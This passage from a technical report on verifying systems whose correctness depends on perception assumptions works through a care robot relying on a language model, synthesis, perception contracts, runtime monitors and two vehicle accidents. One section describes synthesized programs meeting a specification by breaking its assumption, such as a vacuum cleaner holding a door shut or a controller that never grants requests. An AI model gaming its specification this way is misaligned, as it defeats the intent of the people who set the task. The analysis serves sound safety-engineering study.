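The result in the top row is the weakest. A single false report at step 5 makes "A always holds" false for the entire run, so even a violation of P at step 2, before the false report, would be consistent with the theorem. Abadi and Lamport's reading, in the middle row, rules this out. A holds through step 4, so P must hold through step 5. From step 6 onwards, the robot may do anything, even if the language model never makes another mistake.

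The care robot meets the condition in the bottom row, because its proof needs the assumption only for the report the robot is about to act on. The false report therefore leaves only step 6 without the proof's guarantee. If Mrs. Adler's request still stands at step 7, the robot has a correct report by then and the proof applies again.

This is because the robot has almost no memory. If it read each report once and relied on it for an hour, one false report would leave it unprotected for that whole hour. The rescue robot is more vulnerable because it crosses each square off its list after visiting it. If it misses someone in a square, it can conclude that the area is empty and leave, and later correct readings from other squares don't correct that mistake.

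A program cannot predict when its surroundings will break the assumption, but it may be able to break the assumption itself. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a football coach who promises to win if no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

They are concerned with synthesis, in which a tool generates a program from a specification and will exploit any loophole in it. In one example, the program must grant each request at the next step. It may assume that requests keep coming and that nobody repeats a request before it is granted. A program that never grants anything satisfies this specification, because anyone who makes a request must then either repeat it too early or stop asking, and both break the assumption. *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (Krishna,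 Mallik and Suman, 2026) describes a vacuum cleaner that must keep visiting every room provided that every door keeps opening. It can satisfy the specification by parking against a door and holding it shut.

Under a stricter reading, the program must keep its safety guarantees for as long as its surroundings keep their safety assumptions. This closes the loophole in the first example. Bloem and colleagues show that the loophole reopens if the program only has to grant each request eventually, because at no point has the program broken its guarantee first. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) instead requires an assumption that the surroundings can satisfy whatever the program does.

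A person writing four lines of rules for a care robot is unlikely to exploit such a loophole on purpose, but it could still happen by accident. If the robot's motor is loud enough to drown out the residents, the transcript is wrong, so the assumption is false and the robot meets its contract whatever it does.

### Which errors break which rule

A false input does not always do harm. To see which ones do, we need a second rule, the emergency rule □(emergency ⇒ ◇enter), which requires the robot to eventually enter a room if there is an emergency in it. Suppose the engineers extend the program so that the robot enters whenever it believes "emergency", and prove that it does.

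The robot can be wrong about each predicate in two ways. A missed fact is a true predicate that the robot does not believe, and a false belief is a false predicate that it does believe. The table shows one error at a time, with the robot correct about the other predicate.

| Error | Can it break the privacy rule? | Can it break the emergency rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Missed fact: "private" | yes, the robot may walk in on a resident who asked to be left alone | no |
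| False belief: "private" | no | no, because a belief in "emergency" overrides it |
| Missed fact: "emergency" | no | yes, the robot may have no reason to go in |
| False belief: "emergency" | yes, if the resident has asked for privacy | no |

Two errors together can be worse than either alone. A robot that misses an emergency may still find the resident when it brings the laundry. If it also wrongly believes that she wants privacy, it will not bring the laundry and will miss that chance to find her.

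The two rules also differ in how long an error must last to break them. A missed request for privacy breaks the privacy rule if the error coincides with the moment the robot enters, but a missed emergency breaks the emergency rule, as written, only if the robot never enters the room again. Even an unrelated visit days later would satisfy the emergency rule. A usable version would need a deadline, such as five minutes, and any error that outlasted the deadline could then break it.

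The table can help a designer decide what the robot should believe when it has no report, for instance because the language model has crashed. The choice is easy for "private". If the robot treats silence as a request for privacy, the worst outcome is a false belief in "private", which delays the laundry but breaks neither rule.

There is no such answer for "emergency". Suppose Mrs. Adler has asked for privacy, the robot correctly believes this, and it receives no report about emergencies. She may be talking to her sister, or she may be lying on the floor. The robot's inputs are the same in both cases, so it will do the same thing in both. Going in breaks the privacy rule if she is talking, and staying out breaks the emergency rule if she has fallen.

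This argument applies to any program that decides from those inputs alone, so adding a third value, "unknown", would not help, because the robot would still have to go in or stay out. Either the robot needs more information, or the care home has to decide which rule it would rather see broken. Most people would probably choose to interrupt the conversation, but that is a judgement about the residents' interests, and model checking cannot supply it.

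### Two accidents

In the following two vehicle accidents, control logic that was otherwise working as designed acted on false inputs. Neither is a case of formally verified software failing.

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320, landed in Warsaw in heavy rain. Poland's Main Commission for Aircraft Accident Investigation described the landing in its *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994). The crew expected a crosswind and came in fast, with the right wing low, but the wind had shifted to a tailwind. The right wheels touched down 770 metres from the start of the runway, and the left wheels about nine seconds later, at around 1,525 metres.

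An aircraft that deploys its ground spoilers or reverse thrust in the air may crash, so the A320's logic permitted them only when it had evidence that the aircraft had landed. Reverse thrust required weight on both main legs of the landing gear. The spoilers required either that or wheels turning at more than 72 knots, and the wet runway kept the wheels from reaching that speed. For nine seconds the aircraft rolled along the runway on one main leg, and the pilots could use neither the spoilers nor reverse thrust. It ran off the end and hit an embankment, and two people died.

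In this report's terms, "landed" was a missed fact. The logic used "both legs are compressed" as a stand-in for "the aircraft has landed", but this time the aircraft had landed without both legs compressed. No sensor was broken. The commission, however, found the main cause in the crew's decisions after they received a wind shear warning, and listed the design of the braking systems as a contributing factor.

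The Cruise accident involved a false belief. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, struck her and stopped. It then pulled forward about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour, with the woman underneath. She survived with serious injuries. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reconstructed these events in a January 2024 report to Cruise's boards of directors, which included a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

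Cruise explained the second movement in its recall report to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (November 2023). The software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Its rule after a side impact was to pull over out of traffic, which is sensible when another vehicle has clipped the car. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software, and said the new version would have kept the car stationary in the same situation.

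Cruise's engineers faced a problem with emergencies similar to the care robot's. A car that always stays put after a collision may block traffic or be hit again, and one that always pulls over may drag someone. Whether stopping is safe depends on facts that the machine may have wrong, though stopping is often treated as the safe choice for a machine that is unsure.

### Tolerating violations

Engineers may want a program to behave reasonably even when the assumption its correctness depends on fails. Bloem and colleagues imagine a flight-control system designed to assume that fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 101 arrive, a program generated from that specification may stop serving all of them, because the specification no longer requires anything. A sensible controller would make one plane wait, or respond to all the planes a little more slowly.

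The trouble lies in how A ⇒ P ranks outcomes. It treats three of the four possible cases as equally good: the assumption holds and so does the guarantee, the assumption fails and the guarantee holds anyway, and both fail. Bloem and colleagues propose four goals for a better program:

- It satisfies its guarantees when the assumptions hold.
- It satisfies them as well as possible when the assumptions fail.
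- It keeps trying even when it cannot be sure of success.
- It helps its surroundings to meet the assumptions.

They compared eleven approaches and found that none met all four.

One of these approaches makes a program tolerate a limited number of violations. In *Rapid recovery for systems with scarce faults*, Huang, Peled and colleagues call a system k-resilient if it can recover quickly from each burst of up to k faults, provided it has enough time between bursts. Ehlers and Topcu (2014) adapted the idea to synthesis. As Bloem and colleagues describe it, their method generates a program that keeps its guarantees as long as no more than k violations of its safety assumptions occur between quiet periods long enough for it to recover. When a program can tolerate violations of one assumption or another, but not both, the method lists every choice that cannot be improved in one respect without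 a loss in another, and the engineer picks one.

As designed, the care robot can enter when it shouldn't after a single missed request. The engineers could change this by requiring two consecutive reports without "private" before it enters, except in emergencies. One isolated miss would then no longer let the robot in, as long as Mrs. Adler's request was in effect for both reports.

Resilience to k faults is designed for errors that come and go, so whether it helps depends on why the language model made the mistake. A loose cable or a passing trolley may spoil one report and leave the next intact. But if the model does not recognise "My sister's here, give us an hour, would you?" as a request for privacy, it may well fail to recognise it again a second later, so resilience to k faults is poorly suited to this kind of misunderstanding.

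Other researchers want a small failure of the assumption to cause only a small failure of the guarantee. *Robust Linear Temporal Logic* (Tabuada and Neider, 2015) builds this into the logic by giving formulas several degrees of truth instead of two. *Synthesizing robust systems* (2014) requires a program to return to normal with as few errors as possible after a temporary violation, and to fulfil as many guarantees as it can if something that should keep happening stops happening. Such methods need a way to measure the size of a violation, and for safety properties the natural way is to count steps. By that measure, one misread sentence and one unwanted entry are both as small as a violation can be, even though the entry might matter a great deal to Mrs. Adler.

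Krishna and colleagues apply the same idea to the vacuum cleaner. If one door stays shut for good, the standard specification lets the robot give up on every room. Their method prepares a separate strategy for each set of doors that might keep opening, then estimates from experience which set is the actual one. The estimate is never certain, because a door that has been closed all week may open tomorrow. They prove that the robot still settles on the best strategy in the long run if the doors that keep opening do so within some bounded time and the robot can affect which doors those are only by blocking them. In their tests, this took a few hundred steps.

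### Recovering from violations

A program can also revise its assumption after the assumption fails. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) uses the example of an arbiter, a circuit that gives two devices turns on a shared connection. Its specification assumes that nobody ever locks the connection, and one of its guarantees is that the arbiter grants no access while the connection is locked. In the example, somebody locks the connection, which makes the assumption false.

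An earlier repair method dropped both the assumption and that guarantee. Georgescu and colleagues point out that all the original guarantees can stay if we weaken the assumption instead, for example by assuming only that the connection always becomes available again at some point. Their method found repairs that preserved every guarantee in their case studies, which suggests that engineers often assume more than they need.

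Robots can do something similar while they work. Wong, Ehlers and Kress-Gazit (2014), in *Correct High-level Robot Behavior in Environments with Unexpected Events*, generated controllers with built-in recovery moves and updated the assumptions whenever observations contradicted them. Meng and Kress-Gazit (2024), in *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications*, went further and let the robot acquire new skills. Their method has three steps:

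1. A runtime monitor, a program that watches the running system, compares each change in the robot's surroundings with the assumptions.
2. If a change breaks an assumption, the software relaxes the assumption just enough to allow what it observed.
3. If the robot can no longer guarantee its task under the relaxed assumption, the software searches for new skills that would make the task possible again, and generates a new strategy.

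They tested it on a mobile robot with an arm, which had to carry a cup to one table if the cup was full and to another if it was empty. They broke the assumptions three times during a single run.

| What happened | What the software added | Time to find it |
|---|---|---|
| A stone appeared where the robot meant to put down a block | a new place to put the block | 16 seconds |
| The cup became empty while the robot was carrying it | two moves that led back to the first table | 10.7 seconds |
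| A cone appeared on the robot's route | three moves that led around it | 95 seconds |

The robot recovered each time. Meng and Kress-Gazit also describe violations that their method cannot repair. New skills do not help if the motors cannot carry them out reliably, or if the violation has already made the robot break a safety rule, as when an obstacle moves into where the robot is standing. A care robot already in Mrs. Adler's room is in a similar situation.

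A more basic limit is that the monitor cannot detect a false input that fits the assumptions. In the experiment, a motion-capture system tracked the objects, and a person at a keyboard told the robot whether the cup was full. The assumptions that failed were about how the world would change, and the robot's information about those changes was correct. If the tracking system had kept reporting the stone in its old position, every observation would have matched the assumptions, and the monitor would have detected nothing. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (Aniculaesei et al., 2016) likewise relies on a robot's observations to check an assumed speed limit for obstacles before the robot brakes. When the language model misses Mrs. Adler's request, the robot receives the same two values as it would if she had asked for nothing.

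## How is a contract for a perception component written?

The robot cannot detect a missed request itself, so the engineers have to decide in advance which errors the language model may make. A perception contract states which errors a perception component may make without causing the system to violate its property. The component can be anything that turns raw input, such as images or speech, into the values a controller or agent uses.

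The simplest contract, "be accurate", is a poor one. If it requires every output to be correct, no neural network meets it, so a proof that assumes it never applies. If it requires only most outputs to be correct, the proof fails, because one wrong output may be enough to break the property being proved. A percentage also doesn't show which errors occur. For example, if one transcript in a hundred contains a request for privacy, a language model that never reports a request is 99% accurate but misses all of them.

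Most systems can also tolerate some errors. "You don't need perfect perception," Luca Carlone of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Quanta Magazine in *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (January 2024). The article gives the example of a speedometer that is never wrong by more than 5 miles per hour. A driver who keeps the needle 5 miles per hour below the limit will not speed. Similarly, the care robot does not break the privacy rule if it wrongly believes that a resident wants privacy.

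### What the contract has to settle

For a predicate such as "private", the engineers first have to decide which kind of error the component may make. The privacy rule needs private ⇒ R private, where R again means that the model reports the predicate. This forbids missed requests. The rule also needs R emergency ⇒ emergency, which forbids false alarms. Forbidding both kinds of error for the same predicate is difficult, because the easiest way to miss fewer requests is to report more, including some that nobody made.

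Timing is easy to overlook. Read literally, private ⇒ R private requires a report at the instant Mrs. Adler asks for an hour with her sister, before any program could have processed the sentence. A workable version might require the model to report "private" once a request has been in effect for two seconds, and to keep reporting it until the hour is up or she withdraws the request. The world property must then allow the same two-second delay. The model also needs some way to retain the request after the sentence is no longer in the transcript it reads.

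The contract's assumptions must also include the range of conditions in which the system is supposed to work, which engineers call its operational design domain. For a camera, this might cover light and weather. For the care robot, it might cover the languages residents speak, their distance from the microphone and whether a television is on.

The hardest item to specify is often when the predicate counts as true. Engineers can measure an aircraft's distance from a painted line with a tape measure, but they have to decide whether "I'm a bit tired today" counts as a request for privacy, and whether it matters if the resident says it to her sister and not to the staff. Until they decide, two people can read the same transcript and disagree about whether the model met its contract.

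One way around the problem is to define the predicate by calculation. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) uses embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a trained network represents an observation. It builds predicates from the distance between the embedding of what the robot observes and a target embedding, so a program can evaluate them exactly. However, such a predicate describes the network's output. If the network places Mrs. Adler's sentence far from the target, the predicate "she asked for privacy" is false by definition, even if she did ask.

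*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) reviewed papers on computer-controlled physical systems and found that their safety claims seldom came with explicit assumptions about perception. Many of the analyses seemed to take accurate sensing for granted.

### Working backwards from the property

Engineers can calculate which errors matter. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The system's 24-layer neural network, TaxiNet, estimates the plane's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and the line from a picture of the taxiway. A controller uses the two estimates to steer. The industrial partner supplied two safety properties: the plane must never be more than 8 metres from the centre line, and never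 point more than 35 degrees away from it.

The goal was to find the weakest assumption, meaning the least restrictive condition on the network under which both properties hold. Formally, A is the weakest assumption for component M and property P if, for every component N that M might run with, M ∥ N satisfies P exactly when N satisfies A. Any stricter assumption would rule out some safe networks.

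The method has six steps:

1. Check the controller with perfect estimates. If the plane leaves the taxiway even then, the controller is at fault and no contract on the network will help. This controller passed.
2. Remove the camera and the network. This leaves a finite model of the controller and the plane's motion, in which the estimates can take any value at every step, however wrong.
3. Mark as an error every state in which the plane breaks one of the limits.
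4. Propagate the errors backwards. If a state leads to an error through a step that the network cannot prevent, such as a movement of the plane, that state is an error too. At the end, every route into an error passes through a bad estimate.
5. Merge the runs that look alike. If the same sequence of outputs could end safely or in an error, count it as an error.
6. Delete the errors. The sequences that remain form the weakest assumption, along with any that could never arise, since there is no reason to forbid those.

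Step 2 resembles the approach of Dennis and colleagues, who gave the rescue robot random perceptions to look for properties that hold for any input. The taxiing properties, however, hold for only some inputs, and the method collects those inputs.

In the coarsest version of the model, the plane is left of centre, in the centre (within 2.7 metres of the line) or right of centre. It is heading left, straight (within about 11.7 degrees) or right. There are thus nine possible estimates, and the controller responds to each with one of three commands:

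| Estimated position | Estimated heading: left | Estimated heading: straight | Estimated heading: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left of centre | turn right | turn right | go straight |
| Centre | turn right | go straight | turn left |
| Right of centre | go straight | turn left | turn left |

Now suppose that the plane is really right of centre and heading right. In the model, going straight would take it off the taxiway, and turning right would take it past 35 degrees. It has to turn left, and three of the nine estimates produce that command. This gives what Păsăreanu and colleagues call a local specification:

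- **If the true state is:** right of centre, heading right.
- **The estimate must be one of:** right of centre, heading right; right of centre, heading straight; or centre, heading right.

The first permitted estimate is correct. The second has the wrong heading and the third has the wrong position, but both still make the plane turn left. If the network makes both mistakes at once and reports "centre, heading straight", the plane goes straight and leaves the taxiway. Separate limits on the two errors could not forbid only this combination, because each error is harmless on its own.

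The permitted estimates also depend on where the plane is. If it is in the centre and heading straight, all nine estimates are permitted, because no single command can break either limit. If it is right of centre and heading straight, six are permitted, because the only dangerous command is to turn right.

The network's measured error rates show how little accuracy reveals about safety. Păsăreanu and colleagues estimated these rates from 11,108 images and published them with their model. When the plane was left of centre, the network placed it in the centre 68% of the time. Their model treats position errors and heading errors as independent, so we can multiply the rates to compare two situations near the edges of the taxiway:

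| True state | Estimate exactly right | Estimate permitted by the local specification |
|---|---|---|
| Left of centre, heading left | 31% | 97% |
| Right of centre, heading right | 31% | 74% |

The network is 31% accurate in both situations, but its chance of giving a dangerous estimate is about 3% in the first and 26% in the second. A test that measured only accuracy would miss this difference and would also fail to show that the network is usually good enough.

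A local specification applies to one image at a time, so engineers can test it on any image for which they know the plane's true position. They could also train the network to give any permitted estimate instead of the exact one, though Păsăreanu and colleagues left this for future work. The researchers proved that a network meeting all the local specifications also meets the weakest assumption.

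The assumptions stay small relative to the model as it grows. In the coarsest version, the model of the controller and plane has 99 states and the assumption about the network's estimates has 7. With 101 intervals for distance instead of 3, the model has 92,709 states and the assumption has 301. The calculation for the larger version took 82 seconds on a laptop.

### With and without the true state

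The local specifications refer to the plane's true position, which the system does not know while it is running. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore calculated two assumptions, one over estimates and true positions together and one over estimates alone. The local specifications come from the first. The second can serve as a runtime monitor, which reads the network's estimates and stops the system when the assumption does not permit their sequence.

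In this model, a monitor can detect a dangerous estimate without being given the plane's position, because the starting position and the effect of every command are fixed, so the sequence of commands determines the position at each step. The assumption's seven states correspond to the seven combinations of position and heading that the plane can reach. The same pattern holds in the largest version, where the plane can reach 301 of the 303 combinations.

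In effect, the monitor tracks the plane's position by dead reckoning. If the network reports that the plane is left of centre when it is in the centre, the controller turns right. The monitor now places the plane right of centre and heading right, so it accepts only estimates that will turn the plane left. This works as long as the plane moves as the model predicts. If a gust of wind pushed the plane sideways, the monitor would have the wrong position and could accept a dangerous estimate.

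An assumption that mentions only estimates can never be more permissive than one that also mentions the true state. If a sequence of estimates is safe in some circumstances and dangerous in others, and the assumption does not mention what distinguishes those circumstances, step 5 rules out the sequence, and in the worst case it rules out every sequence.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated how often the monitor would intervene for two versions of the network, one more accurate than the other. For both, the probability that the network violates the assumption tends to 1 as the run gets longer, although it rises much more slowly for the more accurate version. We should expect this from any recurring risk. If the chance of a violation were 1% at each step, the chance of at least one in 500 steps would be over 99%.

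When a violation occurs, the monitor stops the system before the controller acts on the bad estimate, so a violation does not mean that the plane leaves the taxiway. A model checker confirmed that the plane with its monitor never breaks either limit. But the model does not cover what happens after the stop. An aircraft that stops on a taxiway whenever its network makes a dangerous error is safe by this definition, even if the stops cause delays.

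### Contracts that preserve an invariant

The taxiing model divides distances and angles into intervals. Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign developed an approach for continuous quantities and coined the term "perception contract". *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) starts from an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves. If the invariant implies that a car is in its lane, the car never leaves its lane.

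The method starts with a controller that engineers have proved preserves an invariant, assuming the controller knows a car's true position. An estimate of the position is acceptable if the controller still preserves the invariant when it acts on that estimate. The contract is a formula that relates true values to estimates and allows only acceptable estimates.

The permitted error therefore varies with the car's position. A car in the middle of the lane and pointing along the road can tolerate a large error, but a car at the edge can tolerate much less. A single error bound for the whole lane would have to be tight enough for the edge, which would make it needlessly strict everywhere else.

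The choice of invariant matters too. One natural choice for lane-keeping is that every step brings the car closer to the centre line. With perfect perception the controller can manage this, but with a real network it cannot. If the car is a centimetre to the right of the line and the network places it a centimetre to the left, the controller steers right. The car is in no danger, but it has broken the invariant. Astorga and colleagues relaxed the condition to:

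V′ ≤ max(V, ρ)

Here V is √(d² + ψ²), where d is the car's distance from the centre line and ψ is its heading error. V′ is the value of V after the next step, and ρ is a threshold. If ρ is 0, V may never increase. They set ρ to 1, so the car may wander while V is at most 1, which keeps it within a metre of the centre of a four-metre-wide lane. They had divided the possible positions and headings into 40 regions. With ρ set to 1, every training image gave an acceptable estimate in 30 of these regions, up from 22.

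They doubt that people could write such contracts by hand, so they generate them in a loop:

1. A learning program proposes a formula that covers all the acceptable estimates the network has produced on a set of images.
2. A solver searches for an estimate that the formula allows but that would break the invariant.
3. If the solver finds one, the learning program has to exclude it and propose a new formula. If it finds none, the formula is a perception contract.

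The researchers tested this on simulations of an electric vehicle, with 24,144 images, and of a farm robot that drives between rows of crops, with 7,733 images. With the relaxed invariant and their richer set of formulas, the loop found contracts for all 25 of the farm robot's regions, and for all 40 of the vehicle's regions when its speed could vary. Not all of these contracts are strictly proven. Because of rounding, the solver sometimes returned only counterexamples that the formula already excluded, and the researchers then accepted the contract.

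One of the contracts applies when the car is 0.6 to 1.2 metres left of the centre line and turned slightly towards it. Let p be the error in estimated position and h the error in estimated heading, both positive if the network places the car, or points it, further right than it really is. The contract then amounts to this:

| Combined error, p + h | What the contract requires |
|---|---|
| below 0.163 | h is below 0.132 radians, or about 7.6 degrees |
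| from 0.163 up to 0.415 | a further condition on the true state and the estimated heading |
| 0.415 or more | never permitted |

The formula is easier for a solver to use than for a person to interpret, because it adds metres to radians. One part is easy to interpret, though. In this region the contract sets no limit on negative errors, so it forbids errors in only one direction, much as private ⇒ R private does. If the network places the car too far left, the controller only steers harder towards the centre, but if it places the car too far right, the controller may steer towards the edge.

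The set of all acceptable estimates would be the counterpart of a weakest assumption. Astorga and colleagues point out that this set may be too complicated to express in any convenient logic. Their contract is a simpler formula that allows only some of these estimates, chosen to include the ones a particular network produces. A different network may therefore need a different contract, whereas the taxiing assumption depends only on the controller and the plane.

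Both kinds of contract are harder to check than to write. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a perception contract relates the true state to the network's estimate. The network's input, however, is an image, and nobody has formally defined which images correspond to which true states. Tools that prove facts about a network's inputs and outputs therefore cannot establish that the network meets such a contract, so the evidence has to come largely from tests.

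### Choosing the operating conditions

A contract may be impossible to satisfy in fog but easy to satisfy on a clear day. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) therefore searches for the contract and its operating conditions together. Its main example is a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to land, starting 2.3 kilometres away, and has to stay inside a series of shrinking boxes on its way to the runway.

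The algorithm starts with a wide range of lighting conditions and learns from sample images how large the estimation errors are at each position. It then calculates everywhere the aircraft could go with errors of that size. If any possible path leaves the boxes, the algorithm divides the starting positions into smaller groups, removes lighting conditions that produce poor estimates, and tries again. It stops when all the remaining paths stay inside the boxes, or when it finds a group of starting positions from which the aircraft is bound to leave them.

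For one set of starting positions, the algorithm found a contract after 12 rounds. With nearly normal ambient light, it removed a range of sun angles at which glare hid the runway markings. It kept the same angles for much dimmer ambient light, where landing was safe because the sun made up for the dimness. An engineer who wrote "good visibility" into the contract would probably have missed both cases.

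The aircraft stayed inside the boxes in all 30 simulated landings under the permitted conditions, but left them in 8 of 10 landings under the conditions the algorithm had removed. The proof of the safety theorem is sound, but it assumes that the contract covers every estimate, and the contract covered only 92.4% of those sampled.

The same group has since extended these 2023 results. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) replaces the invariant with a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from a goal that has to keep falling until the system is close to the goal. While an invariant can show that an aircraft never strays too far from its path, a Lyapunov function can show that it also returns to the path, in this case to within 3.6 metres. The researchers found suitable operating conditions for landing in a simulator and with Google Earth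 images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports, where they varied the light and the amount of snow.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) addresses the problem that the controller doesn't know the true state. A contract gives the estimates possible for each true state. The paper reverses it to get the true states possible for each estimate, and has the controller act on the most dangerous of them. A driver with a faulty speedometer does the same by treating a reading of 60 as 65 if the true speed could be that high. In simulations of a car following another vehicle, this method prevented 33 of 45 safety violations and lengthened journeys by 2.8% on average. The paper attributes the other 12 violations to errors that the reversed contract, which was learned from data, did not cover.

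*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) also argues for error bounds that vary with the system's state instead of uniform ones, because perception error often depends more on state than on time. The open problems that Mitra and colleagues list in 2025 include networks that engineers keep retraining and perception that depends on a sequence of observations instead of a single one. A language model that reads a conversation may present both problems.

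### From distances to predicates

Some of this work carries over easily to the care robot. The backward calculation needs a finite model, and the robot's rule already has only four cases. The calculation also doesn't use the network's internals, so a language model's size doesn't prevent us from writing a contract for it.

Suppose that the robot enters a room whenever its rule allows. There are four combinations of facts about "private" and "emergency" and four combinations of beliefs, which makes 16 cases. The privacy rule fails only if the resident has asked for privacy, there is no emergency and the robot enters anyway. To prevent this, the robot must believe "private" and must not believe "emergency". The weakest assumption is therefore:

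(private ∧ ¬emergency) ⇒ (B private ∧ ¬B emergency)

We can compare it with two stricter contracts by counting the cases that each allows:

| Contract | Cases allowed, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Every belief is correct | 4 |
| private ⇒ B private, and B emergency ⇒ emergency | 9 |
| Weakest assumption | 13 |

The middle row is the assumption we used in the care robot's proof, and it is stricter than necessary. For instance, it forbids the robot to miss a request for privacy during a real emergency, when the robot may go in anyway. The engineers may still prefer it because they can test each half separately, while the weakest assumption requires transcripts labelled for both predicates. The weakest assumption is also specific to one rule. If the home adds the emergency rule, a missed emergency is no longer harmless, and the engineers have to recalculate the assumption.

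The methods that rely on distance carry over less well. A car can drift some way from the centre line before it leaves its lane, so Astorga and colleagues could relax their invariant and still prove the car safe. The privacy rule has no such margin, because the robot is either in Mrs. Adler's room or outside it. Her request is also either in force or not, so the language model cannot be wrong about it by a small amount.

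A monitor that reads only the model's reports would not work either, because Mrs. Adler's wishes do not follow from the robot's actions the way the plane's position follows from its commands. She may have just asked for privacy, whatever the model has reported so far. The weakest assumption calculated over reports alone therefore forbids every report that would let the robot in. The only model that meets it always reports "private" and never reports "emergency", so the robot stays in the corridor permanently.

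Reversing the contract has a similar result. If the contract rules out missed requests, no report means no request, and there is nothing to correct. If it allows even occasional misses, there could be a request even when none is reported, so a robot that always acted on the more dangerous possibility would treat every absence of a report as a request for privacy.

Mitra and colleagues describe contracts for components that sort inputs into categories. These contracts are based on a confusion matrix, a table of how often each true category leads to each output. Such a contract might allow the language model to miss one request in a thousand. The conclusion about the robot then becomes a probability too, and the engineers need evidence for the miss rate.

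Operating conditions are harder to specify for language than for landing. Li, Yang and colleagues described lighting conditions with two numbers and could sample the whole range in a simulator. Nobody has comparable numbers for the ways people ask to be left alone. The home's contract can be limited to English, but it would still have to cover indirect requests such as "My sister's here, give us an hour, would you?" A contract on "private" and "emergency" also does not cover anything else a resident might want the robot to know.

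The simulator also supplied the aircraft's true position for every image. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that a runtime monitor is valid only if the system correctly translates physical and neural states into symbolic events. No instrument can check that translation for "private", so someone has to read each transcript and decide whether the resident was asking for privacy. Even a careful reader may need to know that Mrs. Adler rarely sees her sister.

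## How can a perception component be shown to meet its contract?

The care robot's proof still lacks evidence for its premise about M₂, the component that supplies the inputs. Proofs about agents that use cameras or other sensors lack the same kind of evidence, and the sensors' contracts are easier to test. Suppose a car's agent brakes whenever it believes "pedestrian", which means that there is a pedestrian in the lane ahead. A neural network reads the camera images, and its contract is pedestrian ⇒ R pedestrian, which means that if there is a pedestrian, the network reports one. Engineers can try to prove that the network meets this contract, estimate from labelled samples how often it fails to, or monitor it while the car is driving.

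### Proving facts about a network

A trained network is a fixed calculation, so a program can prove facts about it. A verification tool takes the network, a set of possible inputs and a condition on the outputs. It tries to prove that every input in the set gives an output that meets the condition, or to find an input whose output does not. An annual competition compares these tools, using standard file formats for networks and specifications. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams took part, on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks.

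The usual input set is one image and its near neighbours. If the network reports a pedestrian in an image x₀, the property to prove, called local robustness, is that it also reports one in every image whose pixels each differ from those of x₀ by at most a small amount ε. There are too many such images to test individually, so many tools pass ranges of values through the network instead.

For example, suppose a network takes two pixels, p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, and ε is 0.1. One neuron computes p − q and another computes p + q. The network reports a pedestrian if 3(p − q) − 0.5(p + q) is above zero.

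| Quantity | Range if ε = 0.1 | Range if ε = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| p | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.48 to 0.72 |
| q | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.08 to 0.32 |
| p − q | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.16 to 0.64 |
| p + q | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.56 to 1.04 |
| lowest possible score | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.48 − 0.52 = −0.04 |

With ε at 0.1, the score cannot fall to zero, so the tool has proved the property. With ε at 0.12, the calculation is inconclusive because it combines the lowest value of p − q, which needs a small p, with the highest value of p + q, which needs a large p, and no image has both. The property still holds, since the true lowest score is 0.08, but to prove it the tool has to split the ranges or track how the two neurons depend on each other. In a network with millions of neurons, this extra work is most of the difficulty.

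Even when the tool succeeds, the result proves much less than the contract requires. It covers only one image and its neighbours, and if the pedestrian takes a step to the left, many pixels change by much more than ε. The result also does not depend on what is actually in the picture, so if the network overlooks a pedestrian, a tool may be able to prove that it overlooks her in every neighbouring image too.

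To prove the contract itself, engineers would need to give the verification tool the set of all images that show a pedestrian. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, ask how to specify a module that distinguishes humans from other objects, and they suggest that for some tasks writing a specification may be impossible. This is difficult because a formula that picked out exactly the images with pedestrians would be a perfect pedestrian detector, and the car could use it in place of the network. In 2026, *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* still described formal specification over learned representations as an open challenge.

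Seshia and colleagues recommend specifying the whole system rather than the perception network. For example, "the car keeps a minimum distance from every object" is a precise requirement that doesn't mention the network. This is good advice about what to prove, but an assume-guarantee proof of the requirement still needs a premise about what the network reports.

Another approach is to define the set of possible images mathematically by modelling how a particular camera forms them. Researchers have done this for aircraft landing cameras and racing-car laser scanners, but a street with pedestrians is much harder to model than a runway. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) consider such sensor models too limited to generalise to real-world systems.

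### Counting errors

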